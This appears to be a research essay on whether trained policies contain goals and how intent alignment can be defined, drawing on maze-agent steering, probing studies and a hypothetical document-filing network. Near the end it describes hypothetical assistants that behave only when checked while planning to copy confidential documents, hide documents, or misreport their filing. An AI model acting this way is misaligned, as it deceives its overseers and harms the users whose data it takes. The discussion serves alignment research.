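Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper takes its results as evidence that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This drew a good deal of criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the fraction of error due to variance can mislead. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias is almost perfectly reliable, yet nearly all its error counts as incoherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that this would still be a better position to be in, because any wrong goal the model pursued would vary from one occasion to the next. He also apologized for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post. A co-author conceded that "coherence" was a confusing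 word for consistency across attempts, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

RobertM also pointed out that bias can come from a lack of ability. The small networks in the optimization experiment missed the lowest point because they were bad at the task, not because they were aiming somewhere else. This considerably weakens the conclusion about objectives. Every example in the training data came from an algorithm seeking the same lowest point, so the networks had no obvious other goal to learn. A fall in bias may mean only that larger networks are more competent.

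They also disagreed about the effect of model size. RobertM read most of the experiments as showing that coherence stayed the same or improved in larger models. Sohl-Dickstein thought the answer depended on how one weighs the experiments, and claimed only that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues also call the relationship inconsistent.

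The finding about longer reasoning holds up better, though its explanation is uncertain. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, the finding may reflect the questions rather than the models, because a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. The table shows that failing a test more often, by itself, lowers the score, which counts against a commenter on RobertM's post who thought the result was trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* also objects that a single number combines failures with different causes and remedies.

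Low variance and a wrong goal don't always go together, either. Another commenter cited the CoinRun agent in the paper's defence and argued that a capable system with the wrong objective should fail the same way each time. Someone else replied that the best strategy in many games is to randomize, so a perfectly goal-directed player may look incoherent. If Alice would get a question right and Bob would refuse it, a model that picks one of them at random also looks incoherent, with an error-incoherence of 0.5, although each policy is entirely consistent. After reinforcement learning on label A, the same model refuses every question labelled B, and its error-incoherence on those questions is 0.

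The main limitation of the result is the choice of tasks. Science questions and programming tests seldom put two goals in conflict, as moving the coin did. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a part that comes from the model missing its training objective and a part that comes from an objective that isn't what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate wherever the objective was badly chosen. CoinRun raises a different concern, because its objective was correct. The agents reliably reached the coin in the original levels, so an analysis of their errors there would have found very little bias, and only moving the coin revealed that they weren't pursuing it.

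## Can a goal be found inside the network?

Tests like moving the coin in CoinRun work only if somebody thinks of them. If a policy stores its goal somewhere in its activations, an investigator might find the goal there before the policy goes wrong. This could work even if the policy doesn't search.

There are three things to look for that fall short of search:

1. The network encodes the goal, so that a probe can read it from the activations.
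2. The encoding causes the behaviour, so that changing it changes what the policy does.
3. Editing the encoding redirects the policy, which then makes its way to the new target about as competently as it went to the old one.

Suppose that the reward in the five-cell corridor can be in any cell. Four simple policies would do differently on these tests:

| Policy | Encodes the reward's position | Encoding affects its moves | Editing redirects it |
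|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right and can't see the reward | No | No | No |
| Sees the reward but always goes right | Yes | No | No |
| Goes right if the reward is in cell 5, otherwise moves at random | Yes | Yes | No |
| Looks up its move in the 20-entry table | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If someone edits "cell 5" to "cell 1" in the policy that sometimes moves at random, the agent starts to wander instead of heading for cell 1. Damage to almost any part of a network will change its behaviour, so redirecting the agent to a new target is much better evidence of a goal than merely changing what it does. But redirection doesn't require search, since the 20-entry table can also be redirected and it only looks things up.

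### Information that the network never uses

A probe can detect information that a network doesn't use to choose its actions. A network that receives a picture of the corridor, but has learned always to go right, may still pass most of the picture on from its first layer. A probe could then read the reward's position perfectly from that layer, although the later layers don't use it. A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself. Given a picture of a maze, it might learn to find the shortest path, and we would learn little from its success about the network that supplied the picture.

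This is why the researchers who studied the Sokoban and chess networks also edited activations. The edits by Bush and colleagues changed a Sokoban agent's route but not its goal, since the boxes still had to end up on the targets. The grid-world experiment in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) also concerns which of two routes a trained policy takes to the same place. To show that a network contains an editable goal, an edit would have to change the destination.

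### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Langosco's group had made fifteen versions. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner for the first version, anywhere in the top right 2 by 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the 5 by 5 version. Its network has 3.5 million weights and turns a picture of the maze into probabilities for five actions (four moves and standing still).

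When the cheese is outside its old region, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner fork, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was near the corner, few steps from the fork, and close to the fork in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because an agent that compared routes would consider only the number of steps. It suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the approach, though this effect is less certain than the effect of steps.

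About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map of the maze. The researchers found 11 by eye that have high numbers where the cheese is, so the network encodes the cheese's position clearly enough to see without a probe.

To find out whether the agent uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with activations from another maze. If the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent. A further test measured the average change in the action probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes, and included a control:

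| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels mattered more when the cheese's position could differ. But the changes were small, and most of the change occurred even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues concede that this result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's position. They add that the average could hide large changes at a few important squares.

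Then they tried to redirect the agent. They set one activation in channel 55, out of 32,768 activations at that point in the network, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, in some cases ignoring the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, took each square in turn as the target, and calculated

$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t\mid\pi)=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

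Here s_t is the target, t steps away by the shortest path, and π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the agent takes the right step at each point on that path. The formula multiplies these probabilities and takes the t-th root, which gives a typical probability per step. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this probability averaged 0.647 over all targets with the single edit and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited.

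These figures don't measure how often the agent reached its target. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 3 percent of the time, although it might still arrive after correcting itself. The unedited agent also passes through many of these squares on its way to the corner. The edits raised the chances of reaching a target at every distance from the agent's usual route, but more distant targets remained hard to reach. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually still went to the top right. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

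The network therefore meets all three criteria to some extent. It encodes where the cheese is, this encoding affects its moves, and editing the encoding redirects the network within part of the maze.

### A new goal or a false belief?

It is less clear that Mini and colleagues edited a goal. They call the channels goal representations, but a high value in channel 55 could simply indicate that there is cheese at that location. Moving the high value would then give the agent a false belief about where the cheese is and leave its goal unchanged. The same ambiguity came up with Barnett's lunar lander.

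Another of their experiments favours the belief reading. The researchers ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations, which they call the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector, the agent usually ignored the cheese, and often behaved as it did when they hid the cheese from view. Adding the vector did not change how likely the agent was to go for the cheese. If the vector encoded a desire, one might expect adding it to make the agent seek the cheese more often, whereas a belief that the cheese is there would add nothing for an agent that already sees it. Subtracting the vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

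A second vector looks more like a motive. The researchers obtained it by opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze and recording how the activations changed. Adding the vector drew the agent further into the corner, perhaps because it raised the priority of going there, but it could also have made the network represent an open path that wasn't there. Subtracting the vector didn't make the agent less likely to go to the corner, which is hard to explain either way.

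The distinction may not be sharp in so simple a policy. Nobody has found a separate part of this network that stores the fact that cheese is worth approaching. That preference presumably lies in how the later layers turn the map into moves, so giving the agent a different goal, such as avoiding cheese, would require changing those layers.

Later work uses more elaborate edits. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) describes a second trained network that adjusts selected features inside a frozen policy for a group of robots at every step. The frozen policy still produces every motor command, but a trained editor might supply some of the direction itself, just as a powerful probe might do some of the decoding. Redirecting a policy with a single hand-made edit is therefore better evidence about what was already in the policy.

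### Heuristics that depend on context

These results fit well with the general view of Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze study. He expects trained policies, at least early and midway through training, to consist of heuristics that become active in particular contexts, rather than a single line of reasoning about one objective that runs all the time. On this view, one heuristic in the maze would move the agent toward nearby cheese and another would move it toward the top right, and it would be a mistake to ask which of the two is the agent's real goal.

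Turner also argues that such a policy need not represent reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent earns reward by moving right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there, training will favour computations that distinguish exits from walls. There is no similar reason for training to favour a representation of the number the computer stores as the reward. Like Christiano, he cites evolution as a precedent.

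One critic agreed that trained policies probably aren't pure optimizers of anything, but expected reward to matter more as systems come to understand the world better. Because rewards seldom measure the task perfectly, a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will earn more than one that tries to do the task, and training should favour it over time. Turner answers that an agent's choices affect what it learns from. An agent that likes raspberries and foresees that eating a blueberry would change its tastes might avoid blueberries, even if they earned a hundred times the reward. Another participant doubted this, because an agent that could predict the change should also be able to predict the larger reward, and would eat the blueberry.

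The maze network can't settle this argument, because its only input is a picture of the maze, which doesn't show the reward, and it has no evident understanding of its own training. It does show that a policy can develop an editable representation of something that was correlated with reward, and a tendency to move toward a place where reward used to be, without aiming at the reward itself.

### A language model in a grid

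*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looked for goals in a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers gave the model grids drawn in text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal. They asked it for one move at a time and compared its moves with those on the shortest paths. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3 percent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 percent on 15-by-15 grids. Every move was optimal on grids without inner walls, compared with 66.6 percent on the most maze-like grids.

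Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The 75 percent figure is weaker evidence of a pull towards the key than it may seem, because about half of all possible moves in an open grid bring an agent closer to any given object. The figure also rests on few moves, since 97.2 percent of the model's moves in this test were optimal.

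In another version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent, compared with 75.5 percent on the same grids without a key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may have contributed, because it explained how keys work and told the model to get one before trying to open a door. So collecting the key may have been one of the model's goals, or the model may have had a false belief that it needed the key.

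GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before each move, so it can compare routes in words. Only its activations before the reasoning are evidence about whether a policy without search can contain a goal. Even these are imperfect evidence, because the model is about to reason rather than make a move.

The researchers reconstructed the grid from these activations. They gave a probe the activations and the coordinates of a cell, and trained it to predict what the cell contained. A probe with a hidden layer classified about 70 percent of cells correctly. Its highest accuracy was 75.7 percent, on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The decoded map was approximate. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it showed walls poorly. The map's accuracy fell from 75 percent before the model reasoned to 60 percent afterward.

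The researchers then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 percent would have been. They conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That would be very useful for applying Christiano's definition, which allows for honest mistakes. But some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. At every grid size, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, so the map must have left out information that the model used.

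A separate decoder tried to read the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its early guesses to work out later ones:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |

Before the model reasoned, its first five moves could be read correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing. That baseline is easy to beat, though, because successive moves are often the same. After the model reasoned, its next move was easier to read, but sequences of five or more moves were harder. The researchers think reasoning shifts the model's focus from the wider layout to its next action.

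This decoding does not show that the model used what the probes found. To test that, the researchers moved the agent or the goal so that a different move became optimal, and copied activations between the model's runs on the two versions of the grid. Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Replacing them in all layers at once changed the move, but only when they did so at the grid's symbols or at the last token before the answer. Swapping everything the model has computed from the grid's symbols is close to showing it another grid, so that result tells us little about where a goal might be. The researchers conclude that the information is spread across layers, but they leave open whether the activations from which a probe can read the goal's position cause the model's moves.

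### Must a competent agent contain a model of the world?

Probes and edits deal with one network at a time, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment that others can recover. This model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

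The theorem assumes a finite environment in which the agent can see the full state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. Actions may have random effects, but the probabilities don't change over time. The agent receives a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach A, then B", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

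In the proof, we get information from the agent by having it choose between goals. Suppose that moving right from cell 3 of a corridor works with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. We ask the agent to attempt this move ten times and give it two goals to choose from. It can go left first and then aim for at most k successes, or go right first and then aim for more than k. When k = 7, the probability of more than seven successes is 0.68, so a competent agent goes right. When k = 8, the probability of at most eight successes is 0.62, so it goes left. From this switch, we can infer that the move works about eight times in ten.

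In general, if P is the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is within 0.19 of the truth if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and within 0.06 if it can handle goals of 101 steps. Even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the recovered model was accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

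*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. It also shows that an agent needs to be competent at a much smaller set of goals than the original theorem required.

The theorem need not apply to a policy trained for one goal, because we can't offer it the bets. "Always go right" is the best rule for reaching cell 5 whether a move works 80 percent of the time or 30 percent, so the policy's choices contain no information about the odds. The theorem doesn't apply to the 20-entry table either, although the table handles five positions of the reward, because heading straight for the reward is best whatever the odds are. For the theorem to apply, the goals must not only vary but also force the agent to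 choose between outcomes of different likelihood. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain any model.

"Contain" has a weak sense here. The recovery method uses only the agent's choices, not its activations, which avoids the worry that a probe supplied the model. But a gigantic table of correct bets would contain a model in the same sense, even though no part of the table represented a probability. Richens and colleagues make clear that they proved the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also assumes we know which goal the agent is pursuing and uses that to derive the model, so it does not find goals.

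### Are there goals inside agents at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that behavioural and internal methods both mistakenly treat a goal as a thing inside an agent that causes its behaviour. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Part of their case is that goals have no definite boundaries. If a mouse runs to some cheese, its goal might be to eat that piece, to eat any cheese, or to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition, such as being able to eat the cheese immediately, and there is no general method for choosing the right level of detail. Measures such as MacDermott and colleagues' also depend on how the investigator sets up the problem. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable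 as their options multiply.

Looking for a goal inside the network raises other difficulties. Two systems could pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so findings about one may not apply to the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent, as when an astronaut is on her way to Venus but thinks of it only as the Evening Star. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked their progress through a task. They interpret it as showing that an animal can behave in a goal-directed way without representing the goal itself.

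Researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights, but the probes did no better than chance. They concluded that networks don't directly encode goals, which seems too strong. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two groups of networks behave differently, the difference must be in the weights, even if those probes couldn't find it.

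Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, without assuming that the agents have goals. They have no great objection to using measures of goal-directedness as tools, even if the measures' assumptions aren't strictly true, as long as researchers state those assumptions and use the measures where they fit.

A better reply is that a measurement can be relative to something without being a matter of opinion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes this point about formal measures, which score an agent against particular candidate goals and so make the interpretation explicit. Speed is also relative, but two people who agree on what it is relative to will measure the same speed. In the maze, "goes to the cheese" and "goes to the corner" predict different moves at a fork and different results from an edit to channel 55. Anyone who repeats the experiment should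 get the same result.

This reply also answers much of the worry about boundaries. Whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese matters only when the two goals would lead it to act differently, and in those cases an experimenter can swap the cheese and observe what the mouse does, as in a devaluation test. Systems also don't have to share a mechanism, because investigators can test each one by editing whatever representation it has.

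Even given this reply, someone still has to propose the candidate goals. Mini and colleagues knew to look for the cheese and the corner because they knew where the cheese had been in training. A language model trained on much of what people have written has far more possible goals, and an investigator could miss the right one even with full access to the network.

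## How can intent alignment be defined for a policy that does not search?

Even when people agree about what a policy does and how it works, they can disagree about whether it is trying. Suppose a company trains a network to file documents. The network receives a document, a list of ten folders and a message from the user, such as "put this in Taxes". It gets a reward if the document ends up in the folder the user named. In training, that folder was by accident always at the top of the list, but in use it can be anywhere in the list. The network converts each document to the right format, finds the top folder wherever the window is, and puts the document there.

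If users name all ten folders equally often, the network is wrong nine times in ten. Under Christiano's definition, it is misaligned if it isn't trying to do what the user wants, and merely mistaken if it is trying but failing. Suppose investigators have looked inside the network and found no search, only learned rules that lead to the top folder. Researchers have suggested several ways to make "trying" more precise, and they give different answers for this network.

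### When there is no mesa-objective

In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021), Demski proposes defining intent in terms of the mesa-objective, the objective a system uses in its internal search. An agent is intent aligned if the best possible policy for its mesa-objective would be good for humans. Demski thinks this is closer to the idea of intent than a behavioural definition based on what the system actually accomplishes.

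The filing network has no mesa-objective, so the definition doesn't apply to it. Demski says that his proposal works "provided that there is a mesa-objective at all". The misfiling then counts only as a failure of robustness, meaning that the network does well on its training objective in training but not afterwards. We would have no reason to ask about the network's motives.

The advantage of this approach is that a mesa-objective exists inside the network, so an investigator could find it and use it to predict what the network will do next. If the network did search, and scored its plans by whether the document ended up at the top of the list, we would know what it was trying to do.

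Defining intent by a mesa-objective works worst for systems that are competent but have no clean search. A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that if acting intentionally requires a mesa-objective, humans can't do it. He wanted a notion of intent that also covers messy and competing internal representations, such as the ones in the maze network that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A system can also do harm when its intent alignment is undefined, which would be easy to overlook. For example, a hospital's filing network could misplace thousands of patients' records without having any intent to assess.

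Another commenter suggested defining the mesa-objective as whatever the agent would turn out to pursue if an experimenter could put it in every possible environment. He cited a proof that such an experimenter could determine the agent's reward function except for its scale and zero point. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and an agent that always acts optimally.

This removes the need for search, but it might give the filing network an uninformative objective. Suppose the experimenter swaps the controls, so that the command for the top folder sends documents to the bottom one. If the network keeps giving the same command, its objective can't have been to get documents into the top folder. The only objective left is to give that command, which is no more informative than the objective we could write down for a brick.

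### The objective that fits the behaviour

Demski was responding to Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), which defines intent alignment using the behavioral objective, meaning the objective that the agent's behaviour appears to optimize. An agent is intent aligned if the optimal policy for that objective would take no actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. The optimal policy is what the agent would do if it never made mistakes. Hubinger uses a separate term, capability robustness, for how well the agent performs on its behavioral objective in new conditions.

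We can find the filing network's behavioral objective with MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. In training, "use the top folder" and "use the named folder" both predict every choice perfectly, so each scores ln 10 (about 2.30) per document. In deployment, "use the top folder" still scores 2.30, but "use the named folder" drops to 0 because the network picks the named folder no more often than chance.

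So the behavioral objective is to put documents in the top folder. A policy that did this perfectly would still misfile nine documents in ten, so the network isn't intent aligned. It is capability robust, though, because it is very good at putting documents in the top folder. On this definition, the misfiling counts as success at an unintended objective, rather than as a failure to try or a failed attempt.

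The definition's main advantage is that it applies to policies that do not search. Hubinger says that a model can be intent aligned without being a mesa-optimizer.

This definition is weak because it depends on identifying mistakes. We could also say that the network wants to use the named folder and falsely believes that this is always the top one. To rule that out, we need a method of inferring objectives that distinguishes mistakes from other actions. The method has to allow for mistakes, because otherwise the objective we infer just restates the policy, and every agent succeeds perfectly at its own objective. But then we need a way to tell a mistake from a strange preference. Hubinger suggests imagining perfect inverse reinforcement learning with infinite data, but a reviewer of his post thought it was far from clear what "perfect" would mean.

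The reviewer's example was an AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. According to Hubinger, an agent that is both intent aligned and capability robust will always act acceptably. The researcher means well but causes a catastrophe, so by this reasoning she must lack capability robustness. The reviewer couldn't see how she lacks it. Christiano can say she made an honest mistake, but only by relying on a notion of motive that he leaves undefined.

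### Leaving goals out

Another approach, which Demski calls generalization-focused and associates with Rohin Shah, doesn't require specifying a network's goal. The developer has to get good behaviour in training and then make sure the network never does anything unacceptable outside training. The most worrying failure is goal misgeneralization, because a system that stays competent can do more damage than one that becomes inept.

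The filing network is a clear case because it still converts documents and navigates the screen but doesn't put the documents where the user asked. We can say this without inspecting the network or having a theory of what it wants. The diagnosis also suggests shuffling the folders during training as a remedy. Demski sees another possible advantage in that the approach relies less on the assumption that the worst catastrophes will be intentional.

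The hardest cases are those where it's unclear what counts as a capability. We said that the filing network has the necessary capabilities but the wrong objective. However, it may be unable to match the name in a message to the name on a folder, since training never required it to. If so, we could equally describe the failure as a missing capability. The same is true of the CoinRun agents, which never learned to pursue a coin, and of almost any failure in new conditions.

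This ambiguity may not matter much to someone who only wants to prevent failures. But Christiano's definition requires separating bad motives from lack of skill, and the ambiguity prevents the generalization-focused approach from doing that.

### The best program the machine can run

People often say of someone who failed that they did the best they could. Computer scientists have a precise version of this standard, called bounded optimality. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), developed it because perfect rationality demands the best action at every moment, and real machines can't work that out in time. A chess program that calculates everything might choose the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They therefore ask for the best program that a given machine can run:

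$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

M is the machine and 𝓛_M is the set of programs that can run on it. **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V is the average utility that program l achieves in them. As with amortized optimization, the program with the highest V need not maximize anything when it acts. The utility function belongs to the designer. Some programs may represent it, but Russell and Subramanian say this is "by no means required".

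Their main example resembles our filing network. A machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. If the time between letters is fixed, the best program is the most accurate single network that finishes in time. Suppose three networks take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right 20, 50 and 70 percent of the time. With 6 seconds between letters, the best program is the 5-second network, even though it sends half the letters to the wrong bin.

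When the time between letters varies, it can be better to run several networks in order from fastest to slowest and use the best answer available when the next letter arrives. In a simulation with 40 possible networks and letters arriving about every ten seconds, the best sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single network.

This makes bounded optimality an attractive standard for trying, because it holds a system only to what its hardware can do. Suppose the filing network's hardware can run only two programs. One always uses the top folder, and the other reads the name and picks the right folder 97 percent of the time.

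| Share of documents meant for the top folder | Always use the top folder | Read the name | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (training) | 1.00 | 0.97 | Always use the top folder |
| 98% | 0.98 | 0.97 | Always use the top folder |
| 10% (use) | 0.10 | 0.97 | Read the name |

The filing network does as well as possible by the standard of its training, where reading the names would have been worse, but very badly by the standard of its actual use. The answer therefore depends on which environments we choose. The computer scientist Sanmay Das identifies this choice as one of two questions that bounded optimality leaves open. The other is how to find the best program. That is usually intractable, so we may never know how far a large network falls short of it.

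We could instead judge each decision by the information, time and resources available when the system made it, as *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests. By that standard, the filing network's errors in use are hard to excuse, since the folder's name was in the message. But the paper counts a decision as correct if it is reasonable given what the agent knows, and it's debatable whether a network knows a name it receives and ignores.

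Russell and Subramanian also have a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets it if running on a machine faster by some constant factor would make up for its shortcomings in all sufficiently complex environments. This helps distinguish a lack of resources from a bad program. A faster machine would help an assistant that reads folder names correctly but too slowly, but it would only make the filing network put documents in the top folder sooner. Speed can't make up for missing knowledge, though, so an assistant that has never seen the abbreviation "Rcpts" would go on misunderstanding it on any machine, even if it meant well.

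Bounded optimality is weakest as a definition of intent alignment when a system behaves well for the wrong reasons. An assistant might file everything correctly because it wants to stay in service until it can copy the documents. As long as it files correctly in every environment we count, it has the same value as an honest assistant with the same record. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because aligned behaviour can be useful to a system with other aims.

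Two more assistants show how the approaches differ. One follows the folder names but misreads a few of them. The other searches for plans that will let it copy confidential documents and files correctly only while someone is checking.

| Basis of the definition | Always uses the top folder | Misreads a few names | Behaves only when checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa-objective | Undefined | Undefined, unless it searches | Misaligned |
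| Behavioral objective | Misaligned | Aligned but imperfect | Misaligned, if the data include unchecked work |
| Generalization | Capable, but the intended objective fails to carry over | Limited capability | Capable, but fails when unchecked |
| Bounded optimality | Best for training, poor in use | Perhaps the best available | As good as an honest assistant, if only checked work counts |

Only the mesa-objective definition could identify the third assistant's motive before it misbehaves, but it does not apply to the first assistant. The behavioral definition gives sensible results for all three, provided someone has seen enough of their behavior.

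### Doing "what H wants" under that description

Christiano's definition has a further condition that none of these proposals includes. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, he says he intends it *de dicto* rather than *de re*. Suppose A thinks H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Read *de re*, "A is trying to do what H wants" is false, because A is trying to buy apples and H doesn't want apples. Read *de dicto*, it is true, and Christiano counts A as aligned, because A is trying to do *whatever H wants* and has made a mistake about what that is.

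*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that wanting the same things as H doesn't make A intent aligned in Christiano's sense. If both simply want as many apples as possible, that isn't enough, because A must act on something like a hypothesis about what H wants.

This condition is demanding for an amortized policy. Suppose the company retrains the filing network with the folders shuffled, and the network learns to match the name in the message to the name on a folder. It now puts every document where the user asked. But it may contain only a rule for matching words, and nothing that represents the user as a person who wants things. In that case, it isn't trying to do "what the user wants" under that description.

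The difference would show when a user's instruction doesn't match what the user wants. A user who writes "put this in Taxes" and attaches a wedding invitation has probably made a mistake. The matching rule files the invitation under Taxes. An assistant with a hypothesis about the user's wants might ask first. Christiano expects an aligned AI to also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask, by considering how important the decision is, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. For example, if there is a 10 percent chance of misfiling a document, and finding it again would take 20 minutes, the expected loss is 2 minutes. If answering a question would take the user 1 minute, the assistant should ask.

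A policy doesn't have to perform that comparison of two options each time it acts. Training could produce a network that estimates from the message and the document what the user wants, and asks when the estimate is uncertain. Such a network would act in a single pass and still contain something like a hypothesis about the user. So the *de dicto* condition requires a representation of what H wants that guides what the system does, but it doesn't require search. Investigators could look for this representation with the methods used on the maze network, by editing what it says the user wants and checking whether the network starts to serve the new wants.

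The original filing network would fail this test even in training, when it put every document in the right place. It is less clear whether that makes it misaligned, since Christiano remarks that alignment is hard to talk about at very low capability, such as when an assistant can't recognize H. The filing network receives the user's messages but shows no sign of recognizing anyone.

Christiano's remark is reassuring about thermostats but less so about powerful specialized systems. A network could become extremely good at trading shares or routing electricity without having any conception of the people it works for. Its capability would be low only in the respect he mentions. If we say that the question of alignment doesn't arise for such a network, the definition doesn't cover a system that could do enormous harm. If we follow his later statement that anything not trying to do what we want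 is misaligned, the definition covers the network, but calling it misaligned no longer tells us anything about its motives.

Nobody has a reliable test for what a system is trying to do, even when the system can talk. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) says that we don't know how to express mathematically that an AI has an intention. Asking the system isn't enough, because we don't know whether to trust its answer. A language model connected to the filing network could easily output "I'm putting this where you asked" while the document went to the top folder. Christiano thinks that "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying".

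### Trying by degrees

Trying may be a matter of degree. Someone can try half-heartedly, and we can place systems on a scale without deciding exactly where trying begins. But the scale must measure more than success. *Focus*, a post about goal-directedness, gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which will consistently lose to its stronger successor, AlphaZero, but is still directed at winning. If a player is bad enough, though, it becomes debatable whether they are playing to win at all.

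The score that Everitt and colleagues proposed for language models avoids this problem by allowing for a system's capabilities. Filing at random among ten folders would succeed 10 percent of the time, and so does the filing network in use. If the network is capable of following names 97 percent of the time, its score is

$$\text{GD}=\frac{0.10-0.10}{0.97-0.10}=0$$

On this assumption, the network isn't trying at all to use the named folder. If it can't read folder names, however, the most it could achieve is also 10 percent, and the score is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The score is therefore a good way to state the original question but doesn't answer it, because the result depends on whether the network can read folder names, and we can't test that by asking it to match names to folders as a separate task.

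Persistence can be a misleading sign of trying, because a policy may repeat an action without any deliberate effort. In another of their tests, Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell down when it reached a certain height, and recorded whether they tried again. If we returned each misfiled document to the filing network, it would put the document back in the top folder every time, which would look like persistence too. The researchers note a similar problem with counting a model's measurements. Models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count may reflect habit instead of deliberate effort.

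A graded score can't by itself distinguish a bad motive from a weak one. Suppose that two assistants could each file 97 percent of documents correctly but manage only 70 percent. The first doesn't always bother to read the name, and the second deliberately hides documents that would embarrass a friend. Both score (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.97 − 0.10), or about 0.69. To tell them apart, we would have to think of other goals they might have, such as protecting the friend, and score them for those too. The second assistant would do unusually well at protecting the friend.

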